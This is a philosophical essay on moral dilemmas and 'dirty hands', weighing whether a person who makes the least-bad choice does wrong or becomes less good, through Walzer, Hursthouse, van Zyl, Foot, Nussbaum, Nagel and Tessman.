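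Suppose one man believes capital punishment is wrong, or that this prisoner is innocent, but joins the firing squad for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him, Walzer says, he cannot have been serious about his belief. If he was serious, he will know that he is guilty, and the blanks will not comfort him. The example separates guilt that rests on a moral belief from guilt that does not. However, Walzer asks us to assume that this man's belief is true. People who deny that there are moral dilemmas will say that the politician's guilt could be just as sincere and still be mistaken.

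### What should happen to the wrongdoer

Walzer compares three views of what should happen to the politician if he really is guilty. He takes them from Machiavelli, the sociologist Max Weber, and the novelist and playwright Albert Camus.

Machiavelli taught that a good man who wants to found or reform a republic must learn "how not to be good"; Romulus, for example, had to murder his brother. If such a man succeeds, he wins power and glory, and people forget his crimes or agree that the results were worth it. Walzer insists that Machiavelli did not think success made the crimes right, since if it did, nobody would need to learn how not to be good. But Machiavelli never says what his hero thinks of himself or what penalty he should face.

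Weber's politician loses his soul by knowingly doing bad in order to do good, and he suffers for it ever after. Walzer sees the value of this self-awareness but distrusts it, because the politician "himself fixes the price he pays". Walzer says that we suspect such people of masochism or hypocrisy, sometimes rightly, and that we do not want people who have lost their souls to rule us.

In Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, Russian terrorists kill and are then ready to die for it. Their execution ends their guilt, and they die happy. Walzer finds this bizarre if taken literally, but he thinks it exaggerates a sensible idea. He compares the assassins to people who break a law for moral reasons and accept the punishment. The politician likewise "commits a determinate crime, and he must pay a determinate penalty", after which his hands are as clean as human hands can be. A definite penalty publicly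 confirms that the act was wrong and limits the politician's suffering. It also makes us look closely at what he did, because we have to work out what penalty would fit. But Walzer admits that hardly anyone is in a position to impose it.

Other philosophers think nobody should punish the politician. Neil Levy argues that a politician who had no genuine chance to act morally does not deserve blame, and Tamar Meisels argues that it is "simply wrong" to punish someone for what we ourselves would have wanted him to do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, C. A. J. Coady adds that if citizens share the guilt for what he did on their behalf, it is hypocritical to punish him alone. Walzer even says that we dirty our own hands by penalizing him, and must then bear a penalty ourselves. Coady points out that this could go on forever.

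These objections are strong against treating the politician like an ordinary torturer but much weaker against expecting him to apologise, compensate the prisoner and perhaps resign. Cristina Roadevin has proposed an even milder response, a form of forgiveness that expresses disapproval of the act and recognises the good he did.

### Gowans on responsibilities to persons

Walzer relies mainly on how people feel and talk after breaking a rule. Gowans, in *Innocence Lost*, tries to explain why a person who has chosen as well as possible has still done wrong, even in conflicts we know how to resolve.

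In Lane's account, Gowans accepts that deliberation always has a consistent conclusion, as people who deny moral dilemmas claim. A person who sincerely thinks she ought to do something intends to do it, and it is irrational for her to intend two things she knows she cannot do together. So Sophie should conclude only that she ought to save one child or the other. But Gowans thinks "wrong" has a second sense, in which a person does wrong if she violates a moral value, whatever the correct conclusion of her deliberation.

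Gowans finds such values in our responsibilities to particular people. Each person has a unique value, so someone who dies can't be replaced the way a broken television can. In Sophocles's *Antigone*, Creon suggests that his son Haimon can easily find another woman to take Antigone's place, and we rightly think this absurd. According to Gowans, we learn what we owe people through our relationships with them and then extend this by analogy to strangers, rather than deriving it from a general principle that guarantees our responsibilities will never conflict.

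Gowans also argues that we can compare responsibilities to decide which should guide us, even though we cannot convert them into a common measure. Fulfilling one therefore does not make up for failing another. Whichever child Sophie saves, she has done nothing for the other, to whom she had a separate responsibility. Similarly, the politician may have been right to put the residents first, but their safety does not compensate the man in the cell. Gowans thinks that utilitarians and Kantians avoid this result only because they no longer treat persons as the direct objects of moral concern.

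Lane objects that if a responsibility is an obligation, as Gowans seems to mean, then a person ought to fulfil it, but Gowans says that she sometimes ought not to. Lane also doubts that values are inconvertible, and thinks that Gowans cannot account for apparent cases of unavoidable wrongdoing that involve no obligation to a person.

The first of these objections is not decisive. Suppose someone loses her savings through no fault of her own and can repay only one of two creditors. She may be right to repay the poorer one, and she still owes the other, but we would not normally say that she did wrong by failing to pay him. Gowans therefore needs a further argument to show that Sophie did wrong, and not just that she has an unmet responsibility. He argues that wrongdoing best explains why her distress is appropriate, but Lane offers a different explanation of the same distress.

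### Whether "right to do wrong" is a contradiction

Most critics of dirty hands say the idea is incoherent. Kai Nielsen calls it a conceptual confusion. He thinks the politician should choose the lesser evil, and may then feel guilty without being guilty. Coady explains that the charge is hard to avoid because defenders of dirty hands seem to mean that a particular act of torture, taken as a whole, is both wrong and not wrong. This is a stronger claim than saying that torture is usually wrong, or that it is wrong in one respect and right in another.

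One way to avoid contradiction is to say that the act is morally wrong but that something other than morality, such as political necessity, makes it right. But if the politician set morality aside, it is hard to see why his choice should count in favour of his moral goodness.

Eggert (2023), in *Dirty Hands Defended*, offers a better way out by separating the moral question of whether an act is permissible overall from that of whether it wrongs somebody. Suppose I turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Saving the five justifies my act, but that justification has nothing to do with the one person's right not to be killed. He therefore still has that right, and I have infringed it. Eggert thinks remorse would be fitting, and that I may owe an apology or some other attempt to put things right.

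This view is consistent, but it uses "wrong" in a weaker sense than Walzer intended, one too weak to threaten anyone's goodness. Walzer calls the politician's act a crime and the politician a guilty man, whereas Eggert takes no position on whether people with dirty hands are to blame.

Walzer could keep the stronger sense of "wrong" by saying that every option was seriously wrong, and that the politician was right to give the order only because it was the least bad. But then refusing would also have been wrong, and Walzer does not quite believe that. In the original essay, he says that a politician who refuses remains innocent, though he may fail in the duties of his office. In a 2023 interview marking the essay's fiftieth anniversary, he still held that a politician who refuses to torture keeps his hands clean, though he fails to protect his citizens.

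If the politician could have kept his hands clean by refusing, he had an innocent option and did not take it, so he was not in a genuine moral dilemma. Christina Nick argues against Walzer that someone facing a choice of this kind can no longer keep his hands clean, because letting people die also violates an important value. Nick's version suits Walzer's purposes better than his own does, because we can more easily think well of a man who had to do wrong than of one who could have stayed innocent.

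### Whether guilt can be faked, and whether it is needed

The politician's guilt is supposed to be evidence for other people, but they can see only what he says and does. If voters admire remorse, ambitious politicians will learn to display it, including those who feel none. Walzer's own suspicion of Weber's hero applies to anyone who tells us how much he has suffered for doing his duty. This is another reason to prefer a definite penalty to a show of anguish, since a politician who gives up his office loses something whether or not he is sincere.

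Tillyris (2019), in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, goes further and denies that a good politician has to suffer at all. If politics regularly requires wrongdoing, and decent people suffer each time, they will either become numb or leave. Tim Farron resigned as leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats in 2017, saying he felt torn between living as a faithful Christian and leading a party. Hoederer, a character in Sartre's play *Dirty Hands*, calmly says that he will lie when he must. Tillyris thinks Hoederer knows the moral cost of what he does but has chosen a political life and accepts what comes with it. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire called this awareness "guilty knowledge", which need not involve feeling guilty.

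Tillyris suspects that philosophers expect such politicians to suffer because they think of inner conflict as a malfunction, an idea that goes back to Plato. The reasoning may be circular, since we infer from the pain of conflict that something has gone wrong in us, and then conclude that we are right to find it painful. Tillyris prefers the view, which Hampshire traced to Heraclitus, that conflict is a normal part of life and even a source of vitality.

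Tillyris is right that acknowledging a wrong is different from being in pain about it, and that the amount of pain is a poor measure of anything. But Walzer expects guilt because the politician believes he has committed a terrible wrong against someone, not because conflict hurts. If the politician says he has done such a wrong and is completely untroubled, we may reasonably doubt that he believes it.

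The same doubt applies to Tillyris's main historical example, Winston Churchill, who ordered the bombing of German cities. According to Tillyris, Churchill understood the moral costs but felt no anguish. Yet Tillyris also quotes Alex Bellamy's judgement that nothing indicates Churchill had moral concerns about the bombing when it began. If Bellamy is right, Churchill's calm may show only that he did not think he was doing wrong.

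Tillyris defends the good politician, not the good person, and grants that we may have to give up hoping for morally decent rulers. That concedes much to the argument that people who do such things are not good. Wiinikka-Lydon (2023) stays closer to Walzer in *Dirty Virtue*. On this account, choosing the lesser evil while recognising it as evil takes a special kind of virtue, and suffering over the wrong is a crucial part of that virtue.

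### Whether praise for guilt encourages wrongdoing

Walzer would say that guilt restrains politicians, in reply to the common worry that the idea of dirty hands gives unscrupulous people an excuse. Politicians can never be certain that a crime is necessary, so he wants them to value the rules enough not to break them quickly or often. Bernard Williams similarly thought that politicians who are reluctant to do disagreeable things when they are necessary are the most likely to avoid them when they are unnecessary.

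This is plausible about guilt that a person dreads beforehand, but he can also come to think that accepting guilt makes up for the wrong. One of Camus's assassins says that nobody can reproach them for anything, because they are prepared to die. W. H. Auden's poem "Spain" speaks of "the conscious acceptance of guilt in the necessary murder", as though accepting the guilt were part of doing the job properly. But the victim has not agreed to this exchange, and a man who kills and willingly accepts his punishment has wronged his victim just as much as one who escapes. János Kis also warns that politicians who repeatedly get their hands dirty may gradually stop noticing that anything is wrong.

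Walzer later became much stricter. In a 2004 essay he wrote that dirty hands are not permissible "when anything less than the ongoingness of the community is at stake". By that standard, neither the candidate's election nor the bombs in the apartment buildings would justify dirty hands. The politician's order would be an ordinary grave wrong, and his guilt would show only that he was sorry for it.

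Henry Shue once allowed that torture might be permissible in extreme circumstances, but he came to think that stories about ticking bombs belong to "dreamland" and distract us from how torture really happens. Officials do sometimes face something similar. Eggert mentions Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy police chief of Frankfurt, who in 2002 ordered his subordinates to threaten a kidnapper with torture because the man would not say where he was holding an 11-year-old boy. Daschner feared that the boy was in imminent danger, but he lacked the near certainty that philosophers usually write into their examples. Someone who expects admiration for bearing guilt may be too ready to act without that certainty.

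Coady suggests that someone who pleads necessity should also try to change the circumstances that made the wrong necessary, or the plea will "ring hollow". Walzer's politician could do this by ending the colonial war, as he promised. That would be much better evidence of his goodness than his remorse, because it might prevent the next prisoner from being tortured.

### Choosing office

Walzer thinks we probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things, much as we have a legal right not to incriminate ourselves. People who go into politics give up this right, sometimes for good reasons. In *Machiavellian Variations, or When Moral Convictions and Political Duties Collide*, Giorgini (2023) concludes that those who do not want dirty hands should stay out of politics.

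By taking office, the politician took on a duty to protect the residents, so his refusal would let them down in a way that a passer-by's would not. He also cannot claim that he wasn't warned. But this hardly makes him a worse person. A doctor who volunteers in a war zone knows that she may have to leave some patients to die, and we do not think less of her for going. If everyone with scruples took Giorgini's advice, only people without scruples would govern us, which is what Walzer wants to prevent.

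Sophie made no such choice. Walzer says his cases "tell us nothing" about what it would be like to fall into such a dilemma. Zaibert (2023), in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands*, thinks that theorists have paid too much attention to politics and that the problem is a moral one wherever it arises. Gowans's account covers Sophie because she has a responsibility to each child.

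Walzer's test does not apply as easily to Sophie. We ask the politician for evidence of his goodness because he sought power over us and will have to use it again. We have no such reason to ask her for it, and her love for her children was clear before the guard spoke to her. If a mother in her position eventually found some peace, nobody should count it against her.

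## The view that a virtuous person decides rightly but her life is marred

Rosalind Hursthouse draws on virtue ethics to reject Walzer's view that someone who chooses correctly in a terrible situation has done wrong. She also rejects the view that such a person has acted well.

Virtue ethicists begin with good character, not with results or duties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), a virtue such as honesty is a deep-seated disposition that affects what a person notices, wants and feels as well as what she does. An honest person refuses to cheat because it would be dishonest, not because she might get caught, and it upsets her when her friends cheat. She also needs practical wisdom, an understanding, usually gained from experience, of what matters most in a situation and how to act on it. Followers of Aristotle, including Hursthouse, add that the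 virtues are the traits human beings need to flourish. "Flourishing" translates the Greek *eudaimonia*, which means a life that really goes well, not just one that feels pleasant. Aristotle thought a flourishing life also takes some luck, since a virtuous person can lose her friends or her health, while Plato and the Stoics thought virtue was enough for a person to flourish.

### The rule and its exception

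Hursthouse's basic rule in *On Virtue Ethics* is that an action is right if and only if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. In one case she discusses, from Bernard Williams, an army commander named Pedro will shoot twenty innocent people unless Jim shoots one of them himself, in which case the other nineteen will live. If a virtuous person in Jim's place would shoot, the rule implies that shooting is right, but Hursthouse does not want to give such a deed "a tick of approval".

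So she adds an exception for tragic dilemmas, which she defines as those that mar even a virtuous person's life. In these, a decision is right if a virtuous person would make it, but the act "may be too terrible to be called 'right' or 'good'".

The exception covers only tragic dilemmas, in which the act is so bad that regret and restitution cannot make it a good one. In *Fallacies and moral dilemmas* (1995), Hursthouse complained that utilitarians and deontologists argue about which option is correct and tend to overlook that a dilemma can be resolved "with remainder", such as regret. An act that leaves a remainder can still be right. If someone breaks a promise for a good reason, after painful thought, with deep regret and some attempt to make up for it, Hursthouse can say that the person acted rightly.

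Hursthouse avoids contradicting herself by distinguishing action guidance from action assessment. The guidance "shoot" settles what Jim should decide, but not whether the shooting is a good act, the kind decent people look for chances to do. She takes the idea from Hume that a good act leaves a person with "inward peace of mind" and a satisfactory view of his own conduct. Jim will not have these after the shooting, and we would think less of him if he did.

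Hursthouse would rather speak of good action, and of acting well or badly, because she thinks the word "right" misleadingly suggests that an act which isn't right must be wrong. On her view, people act badly when they act as vicious people do. A callous man would shoot indifferently or gladly, whereas a virtuous one would do it with "immense regret and pain". The shooting wouldn't be out of character either, as Hursthouse says that a virtuous person might have to be "quite especially herself", using all her virtue and wisdom, to resolve such a dilemma correctly. That includes looking hard for a third option before accepting that there are only two. Since the choice is forced, she is not to blame for it.

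If all this is right, Jim has done something terrible without doing wrong, and what he did is no reason to think he isn't a good person.

### What it means for a life to be marred

When Hursthouse says that a tragic dilemma mars a virtuous person's life, she means that the life goes worse, not that the person becomes worse. A man who loses his wife and children in an accident may be as good as he ever was, but his life has not gone well. Jim's misfortune is like this, except that part of it is something he did himself. According to Hursthouse, his life is marred because he faced the choice, not because he did wrong or because he did right. Someone who agreed with the Stoics that virtue is enough for flourishing would have to deny this and say that if Jim chose well, his life is going as well as before.

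Hursthouse predicts that Jim will be unhappy, but she also thinks that if a person has intentionally done something very terrible, this *should* haunt the rest of her life, even though she is blameless. If Jim stopped thinking about the dead man after a week, he would sleep better, but we would doubt that he was virtuous. A tragic dilemma therefore does more damage to a good person's life than to a callous one's, because a callous person can stop thinking about what he did.

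Kawall (2021), in *Virtue Ethics, Narrative, and Revisionary Accounts of Rightness*, asks how haunted a person must be for her life to count as marred. He asks whether it is enough that every few days she remembers what she did and feels sad for an hour or two, and whether it would be wrong for her to see a therapist. Kawall presumes that Hursthouse would allow the therapist, and surely she should, since a person can try to recover without pretending that nothing happened. The question about degree is harder to put aside, because on Hursthouse's account whether the act can be right depends on whether it mars the person's life.

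### Van Zyl's objection

Van Zyl grants that guidance and assessment can differ, but sees no good reason to think that they do in tragic dilemmas. The virtuous person Hursthouse describes faces the dilemma through no fault of her own, makes the right decision, and is not to blame for what she does. In any other situation we would say that such a person had acted well. Van Zyl asks how her act, if it isn't morally wrong, could be "terrible" in a way that stops us from saying so here. She finds three possible answers in Hursthouse's work and rejects them all.

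One argument is that the act is typical of vicious people, who kill, betray trust and violate others' rights. But Hursthouse's own rule is based on what a virtuous person would do in her actual circumstances. Virtuous people don't ordinarily order torture. If a virtuous person would order it in the politician's circumstances, as Hursthouse allows, then virtuous people sometimes do such things too, though for different reasons than vicious people.

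Another possibility is that the act breaks an absolute prohibition. Hursthouse doesn't want virtue ethics to be "soft and conciliating", and she thinks Aquinas, Anscombe and Geach could be right that some acts are forbidden in all circumstances. But her only example is sexually abusing children for pleasure. No virtuous person would do that, so her basic rule already condemns it without exception. Torture is harder for her. If the politician breaks an absolute prohibition by ordering it, he acts wrongly, which she denies. If his circumstances keep it from being wrong, the prohibition was not absolute.

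The last possibility is that the act is terrible because it ruins the life of the person who does it. This fits best with what Hursthouse says about marred lives. The first of van Zyl's two arguments against it is about luck. Calling an act right or wrong seems to imply that the person had control, and Hursthouse respects this when she refuses to blame the virtuous person for a forced choice. But she also refuses to say that the person acted well, and so withholds praise because of something equally outside that person's control.

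The second argument is that Hursthouse elsewhere accepts that acting well can ruin a person's life. She calls the virtues "the only reliable bet" for flourishing, but admits that a person might end up dead or with her life in ruins because of her virtue. Someone who goes to prison for hiding refugees, for example, has ruined her life by a good act. It is hard to see why Jim's act should not count as good just because it ruins his life.

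The second argument seems to refute the idea that ruining one's own life stops an act from being good. The first is weaker, because it is unfair to blame people for what they cannot help, but usually not unfair to withhold praise for the same reason. A strong swimmer who never comes across anyone drowning cannot fairly complain that nobody calls her a hero. Van Zyl agrees that some situations offer no chance to act in a praiseworthy way, such as an accident in which nobody can do anything, or a choice between two kinds of toothpaste. But she points out that tragic dilemmas require a decision, and that making it well takes courage and wisdom.

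Van Zyl concludes that a virtuous person can act well in a tragic dilemma. Such a person decides correctly, with the pain the situation calls for, and for the right reason, which is to prevent something even worse. Her act is terrible only in the sense of being dreadful, and she may have a clean conscience, though she should still feel sorrow. Lane similarly thinks that distress can be appropriate after a right act.

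Van Zyl also doubts that we should build a marred life into the definition of a tragic dilemma. After the person acts, she still has to decide how to respond to what she did, including whether she owes someone an apology or an explanation, and whether it would be disrespectful to go on with her life much as before. Van Zyl says that a courageous person would sometimes overcome her grief because her family needs her. At other times the only appropriate response might be to mourn for the rest of her life, or even to take her own life. That last suggestion is very hard to accept, because on van Zyl's view the person has acted well and has nothing to feel guilty about. Her point that people have some choice about how to live afterwards is much more plausible, and it counts against Hursthouse's assumption that the dilemma itself settles whether the person's life is marred.

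### Foot on what makes acting well difficult

Aristotle's followers have a reason to resist van Zyl's conclusion. Aristotle held that a fully virtuous person takes pleasure in acting well. Someone who does what she should only by overcoming a desire to do otherwise is "continent", or strong-willed, which is good but not as good as being virtuous. Stohr (2003), in *Moral Cacophony*, reports that contemporary virtue ethicists widely accept that a virtuous person finds it easy and pleasant to act virtuously. If so, someone who acts in anguish is either not fully virtuous or not acting well.

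Philippa Foot answers this worry in *Virtues and Vices* (1978) by arguing that difficulty in acting well counts against a person when it comes from a flaw in her character, but not when it comes from her circumstances. Suppose a woman sees a stranger drop a full purse and finds it hard to give it back. If she finds it hard because she is tempted to keep things that aren't hers, she is less honest than someone who would return it without a second thought. If she finds it hard because she is very poor, she shows more virtue by returning it. In the same way, someone who helps a visitor despite deep grief shows more kindness than usual, while someone who has to overcome indifference to the visitor's suffering shows less.

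A tragic dilemma is hard because of the circumstances. If anything, it is a clearer case of this than the purse, because even an honest poor woman might feel the pull of the money, while Jim finds it hard to shoot because he cares about the man. That care is part of being good. A mother who found Sophie's choice easy would love her children less than Sophie did. Hursthouse herself accepts Foot's distinction and says that someone who enjoys danger and pain is a "daredevil maniac" or a masochist, not a brave person, so she could hardly say that a virtuous person must enjoy what she does in a tragic dilemma. Stohr gives a less extreme example, an employer who has to lay off half of a loyal staff in an economic crisis and should do it with a sense of loss.

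Foot's distinction also allows us to criticise some people who suffer over the right decision. The politician might agonise because of what he is about to do to the prisoner, or because he fears the newspapers will find out. If he is mainly worried about the newspapers, his difficulty comes from his character and reflects badly on him.

### Agamemnon's change of heart

If a person's feelings matter in this way, she might choose correctly and still show herself to be bad by how she acts. Martha Nussbaum thinks this happens to Agamemnon. In *Aeschylus and practical conflict*, a chapter of *The Fragility of Goodness*, Nussbaum (2001) says that sacrificing his daughter Iphigenia seems clearly preferable to refusing. If he refused, Iphigenia would still die, along with everyone else, and he would have deserted his allies and disobeyed Zeus. At first he sees how bad both options are. He weeps,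 strikes the ground with his staff and asks, "Which of these is without evils?"

Once Agamemnon has decided to kill his daughter, his attitude changes. In Nussbaum's translation, he says that it is "right and holy" to desire her blood passionately, and adds that he hopes all will turn out well. Jackson and Vermaak explain in *Blaming Agamemnon* that Nussbaum takes the chorus of old men to condemn him for this attitude, not for his decision. He seems to think that because he chose correctly, he may feel good about the killing. The chorus dwell on its pitiful details, which he no longer notices. He could have killed her with hesitation and revulsion, and so stayed loyal in some way to the value of her life.

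In *Martha Nussbaum: Applying the Lessons of Ancient Greece*, a television interview with Bill Moyers, Nussbaum applies the point to an ordinary conflict between a work meeting and a child's school play. A parent may be right to go to the meeting. But if she concludes from this that she needn't care about missing the play, Nussbaum calls her callous. A commitment that gives way to another still matters, and a good person will feel the loss.

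Nussbaum disagrees with Hursthouse about the act, since Nussbaum thinks tragedies like this one show real wrongdoing by otherwise good people. But her point about Agamemnon's attitude doesn't depend on this. Hursthouse and van Zyl both require a virtuous person to act with regret, so they can also say that Agamemnon decided rightly but acted badly. Another father could make the same decision and act as a good father would.

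It is less clear that Aeschylus meant this. Jackson and Vermaak agree with Nussbaum that Agamemnon did not bring the dilemma on himself and that he decided correctly, but they find little evidence that the chorus blame him for his feelings. Other characters in the play also pray for things to turn out well, usually in anxiety or despair, so Agamemnon's words may not be optimistic. The chorus may also have no single considered view. They describe his dilemma fairly and then, as people do, react with horror to the killing.

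Jackson and Vermaak also compare Agamemnon with his son Orestes, whom Apollo orders to kill his mother. Orestes hesitates, then turns brutal to go through with it. Perhaps Agamemnon, too, has to make himself a "monster" because he is naturally sensitive and could not otherwise do what he must.

The comparison raises a difficulty for Nussbaum's view even if she is right about the play. Many people have to suppress their feelings to do something painful, and we don't think worse of a surgeon who does so during an operation. But a surgeon can let the feelings come back afterward. On Nussbaum's reading, Agamemnon never shows remorse. If he had hardened himself only long enough to kill his daughter, and then grieved for her, his hardness would be much easier to forgive.

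### Judging an act by the life around it

In Hursthouse's account, how an act is assessed depends on the rest of the person's life. Her past matters because a virtuous person would never get into some situations. So does her future, because an act that mars her life cannot be right. The philosopher Daniel Russell has defended this approach. He says that critics misunderstand it because they take "right" to mean permissible or required, whereas virtue ethicists use it to praise excellent acts. In that sense of the word, an act can be what someone ought to do without being right.

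Kawall replies that if virtue ethicists mean "excellent", they should say so, since other philosophers also believe in excellent acts but distinguish them from right ones. On Russell's interpretation, when Hursthouse denies that Jim's act in his tragic dilemma was right, she denies only that it was excellent. Many people who think that he did what he should would agree with her.

Kawall argues that the account is implausible even about excellence. Henri, a petty thief, is a trusted member of a gang whose leaders kidnap a family and plan to kill them. They put him on guard, and he helps the family escape, although the gang may kill him for it and he will probably go to prison. No virtuous person would have had Henri's position in the gang, so his act cannot count as right under Hursthouse's rule. Yet the rule does count it as right when a virtuous person refrains from taking too large a slice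 of cake, which is surely less admirable than what Henri does.

A person's past sometimes takes away the credit for what she does now. Kawall gives the example of Javier, who is supposed to be watching children in a swimming pool but gets drunk and falls asleep. Their screams wake him just in time to save a child from drowning, but nobody should call him a hero. Hursthouse makes a similar point about a man who has promised to marry two women and can now keep only one of the promises. But Javier created the danger himself, while Henri faced a danger that the gang leaders had created. Kawall suggests asking how far the person is responsible for the situation and how serious her earlier fault was, not simply whether a virtuous person could have been in it. This seems a better test, especially since hardly anyone who faces a tragic dilemma was perfectly virtuous beforehand.

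Looking to the person's future causes similar trouble. Kawall describes an army doctor who has to amputate a young soldier's legs without anaesthetic. The screams will haunt him, and he hopes never to do anything like it again. No one would seek out such an act or get peace of mind from it, but most people would call it right and admirable. Hursthouse could say that the doctor acts rightly so long as he acts with regret, but Kawall then asks why the same can't be true of Jim.

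Hursthouse's later work makes her position harder to defend. In a 2006 paper, she used Foot's distinction to explain supererogatory acts, which go beyond what duty requires. A well-off person who returns a purse does only what she ought to do, but if a poor person with unexpected bills returns it, her act is supererogatory because the situation severely tests her virtue. Few things test virtue more severely than a tragic dilemma. Kawall argues that, by this standard, a virtuous person who decides rightly in one has done something better than an ordinary right act, but Hursthouse's earlier book implies that the person's act is not even right.

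Kawall suspects the problem arises because Hursthouse ties good action too closely to the agent's own flourishing. If the virtuous person is supposed to be sorry about the circumstances that made her act necessary, then very few acts are right, because even someone who gives money to Amnesty International is sorry that there are political prisoners. If she is supposed to be sorry only about her own act and its effect on her life, the view looks self-absorbed, since it would be strange to think that the trouble with torturing a man is that the torturer will feel terrible afterwards.

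Hursthouse might answer that the person's sorrow only indicates how terrible the act was, and doesn't make it terrible. Kawall doubts that she can say this, since she writes that such acts fail to be good "because the doing of them" mars a good life. But it would be a better view. Jim's act is terrible because he killed an innocent man, and it should haunt him for the same reason. Out of respect for the man who died, Hursthouse could then refuse to call the killing a good deed, while agreeing with van Zyl that Jim himself behaved well. She would have to give up the idea that Jim's act fails to be good because it damages his life, but van Zyl's arguments give her reason to do that anyway.

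*Neo-Aristotelian Flourishing and Tragic Dilemmas*, a doctoral dissertation at Bowling Green State University, instead gives the agent's flourishing an even larger role. On its account, an action is wrong if and only if it counts against the agent's virtue or seriously damages her flourishing. Every option in a tragic dilemma would seriously damage her flourishing, so whatever she does is wrong. The dissertation also uses Aristotle's account of voluntary action to argue that she is responsible for the particular wrong she chooses.

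The aim is to explain why people react to tragic dilemmas as they do. Those who have faced one tend to feel guilty and tainted and to want to make amends, and we are suspicious of those who don't. It also seems appropriate for their victims to resent or forgive them. The dissertation argues that these reactions can be accurate only if the person has done wrong. Onlookers, however, tend to feel pity and fear rather than blame.

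This account accepts that people in genuine moral dilemmas do wrong, but it weakens the connection between doing wrong and being a bad person. An act can be wrong because of what it does to the agent's life, even if it doesn't count against her virtue. Sophie could then have done wrong and still be as good as she was before, which would also explain why we pity her instead of condemning her.

But the definition has implausible consequences in other cases. Suppose a firefighter rescues a child from a burning house and is left in pain for the rest of her life by her injuries. She has seriously damaged her flourishing, so the definition implies that the rescue was wrong. The definition is also open to Kawall's charge of self-absorption. If the politician's order doesn't count against his virtue, then it is wrong only because it harms his own life, and the prisoner matters only because of what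 torturing him does to the politician.

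## The view that a dilemma can damage a person's goodness

If Hursthouse is right, we can pity Sophie for her marred life without thinking any less of her. Some philosophers, however, think that what happens to a person can make her less good even when she is in no way at fault.

"Less good" could mean several things. Sophie's record could be worse because it now includes a serious wrong. Her integrity could suffer because what she has done no longer fits with what she cares about. Her dispositions could also change afterwards, so that she becomes callous or gives up trying to be good. Each can happen without the others, and the arguments for this view do not support all of them equally.

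### Luck and the moral record

Kant thought that luck has no bearing on moral worth. He wrote that a good will that achieved nothing, through misfortune, would still shine like a jewel. He was relying on the principle, which most of us accept, that we should not judge people morally for what they cannot control. If we learn that a man knocked a child over only because somebody pushed him, we stop blaming him.

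In *Moral Luck*, Nagel argues that we judge people all the time for things that depend on luck, including the situations they face. Ordinary citizens of Nazi Germany had the chance to oppose the regime, and most of them are culpable for not taking it. People in other countries never faced that test, so they are not culpable in the same way, even though some of them would have behaved just as badly. A man who left Germany on business in 1930 and lived quietly in Argentina might have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed.

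The emigrant may have as bad a character as the officer and may only have been lucky that nobody found out, but no prisoner can accuse him of anything. As Nagel says, we judge people for "what they actually do or fail to do". He does not conclude that we should stop caring about control, since our judgement of someone still weakens whenever we notice how much luck went into his act. Nagel thinks we have no satisfactory way to reconcile these two attitudes.

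Circumstantial luck can explain why Sophie faced the choice when an equally good mother never met the guard, but not why choosing was wrong. It therefore doesn't explain how Sophie could have a worse record than that mother. Unlike the German citizens, Sophie could not have passed her test. Nagel also doesn't count it as moral bad luck when a truck driver runs over a child without any negligence, because the driver will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. Sophie is as faultless as the driver, though unlike him she knew what she was doing.

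### Nussbaum on two kinds of goodness

Nussbaum thinks the Greek tragedians understood that luck can harm even a person who is not at fault. In a review of *The Fragility of Goodness* for The New York Review of Books, Bernard Knox explains that she uses "goodness" for both the ethical quality of a life and its happiness. Everyone agrees that luck affects happiness, but Nussbaum holds that it also affects ethical quality, partly because the things a good person cares about can conflict. In Aeschylus's *Seven Against Thebes*, for example, Eteocles can save his city only by fighting his brother to the death. Nobody physically forces him, he knows what he is doing, and a person of his character would normally reject such an act.

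A person could try to protect herself by caring about less. In Sophocles's *Antigone*, Creon is loyal only to the city and Antigone only to her family's dead, so neither feels torn, yet both are ruined. Plato at his most extreme recommended a life of contemplation in which nothing we might lose has any real value. Sophie could have protected herself this way only by not loving one of her children. The most persuasive part of Nussbaum's case is that good people face such conflicts because they are good, so facing one is not a sign of a defect.

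*Friendship and Tragedy*, in *First Things*, objects that people who live for money or bodily comfort also depend on luck. That is true, but a man who cares only about his comfort can lose it without having to betray anyone.

However, facing a conflict is different from being made worse by it. White (1988), in *Rational Self-Sufficiency and Greek Ethics*, notes that Nussbaum, like Williams, thinks it obvious that luck can greatly affect the value of a person's character, and then asks which of the Greeks realised this. Someone who doubts that Sophie is less good would need more argument to be convinced.

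### Tessman on requirements nobody can meet

Tessman (2016), in *Moral Failure*, a reply to critics of her book of the same name, distinguishes negotiable from non-negotiable moral requirements. A negotiable requirement concerns something we can replace or compensate for, and it no longer binds us when a stronger requirement overrides it. For example, if I miss lunch with a friend because I am driving someone to hospital, I can take her to lunch next week. A non-negotiable requirement concerns something we cannot replace or compensate for, and Tessman thinks it still binds us even when we cannot meet it. Saving one child does not make up for losing the other, so on this view Sophie fails whatever she does.

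An irreplaceable loss is a reason to grieve, but it does not show that anyone has failed. Tessman's explanation of the failure starts from psychology. We make most moral judgements quickly and intuitively, and reason about them later, mainly to justify them to other people. A mother whose child is in danger judges at once that she must save him. The principle that "ought" implies "can" could release her only if she stopped to reason about whether the requirement still applied. But there are things that people who love each other should not even consider. Williams said that a man who can rescue either his wife or a stranger has "one thought too many" if he first asks himself whether morality allows him to favour his wife. Similarly, Tessman thinks a loving parent finds it unthinkable not to protect her child. She judges both "I must" and "I can't", and if the second judgement cancelled the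 first, she would lack a certain kind of love.

Tessman does not believe in moral facts independent of us. She thinks we construct morality partly out of such judgements, and that the result need not be consistent. It can include both the principle that "ought" implies "can" and requirements that violate it. She also admits that leaving intuitions unquestioned is dangerous, because ideology can shape them and groups that hold certain values sacred sometimes come to see other people as evil threats to be eradicated.

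Her description of love is convincing, but it supports a weaker conclusion than she draws. A judgement that Sophie should not question at the time may still be false. Years later, a friend could question, without betraying anyone, whether Sophie was required to save both children. He could decide that she wasn't and still think it was to her credit that she could not see it that way.

Tessman's idea of failure is also too mild to support the argument against Sophie's goodness. In that argument, "wrong" implies that blame or guilt would be appropriate. Tessman says that blame, including self-blame, is "not exactly right" for a failure nobody could avoid. Her own response to such failures is a pained recognition that she distinguishes from guilt.

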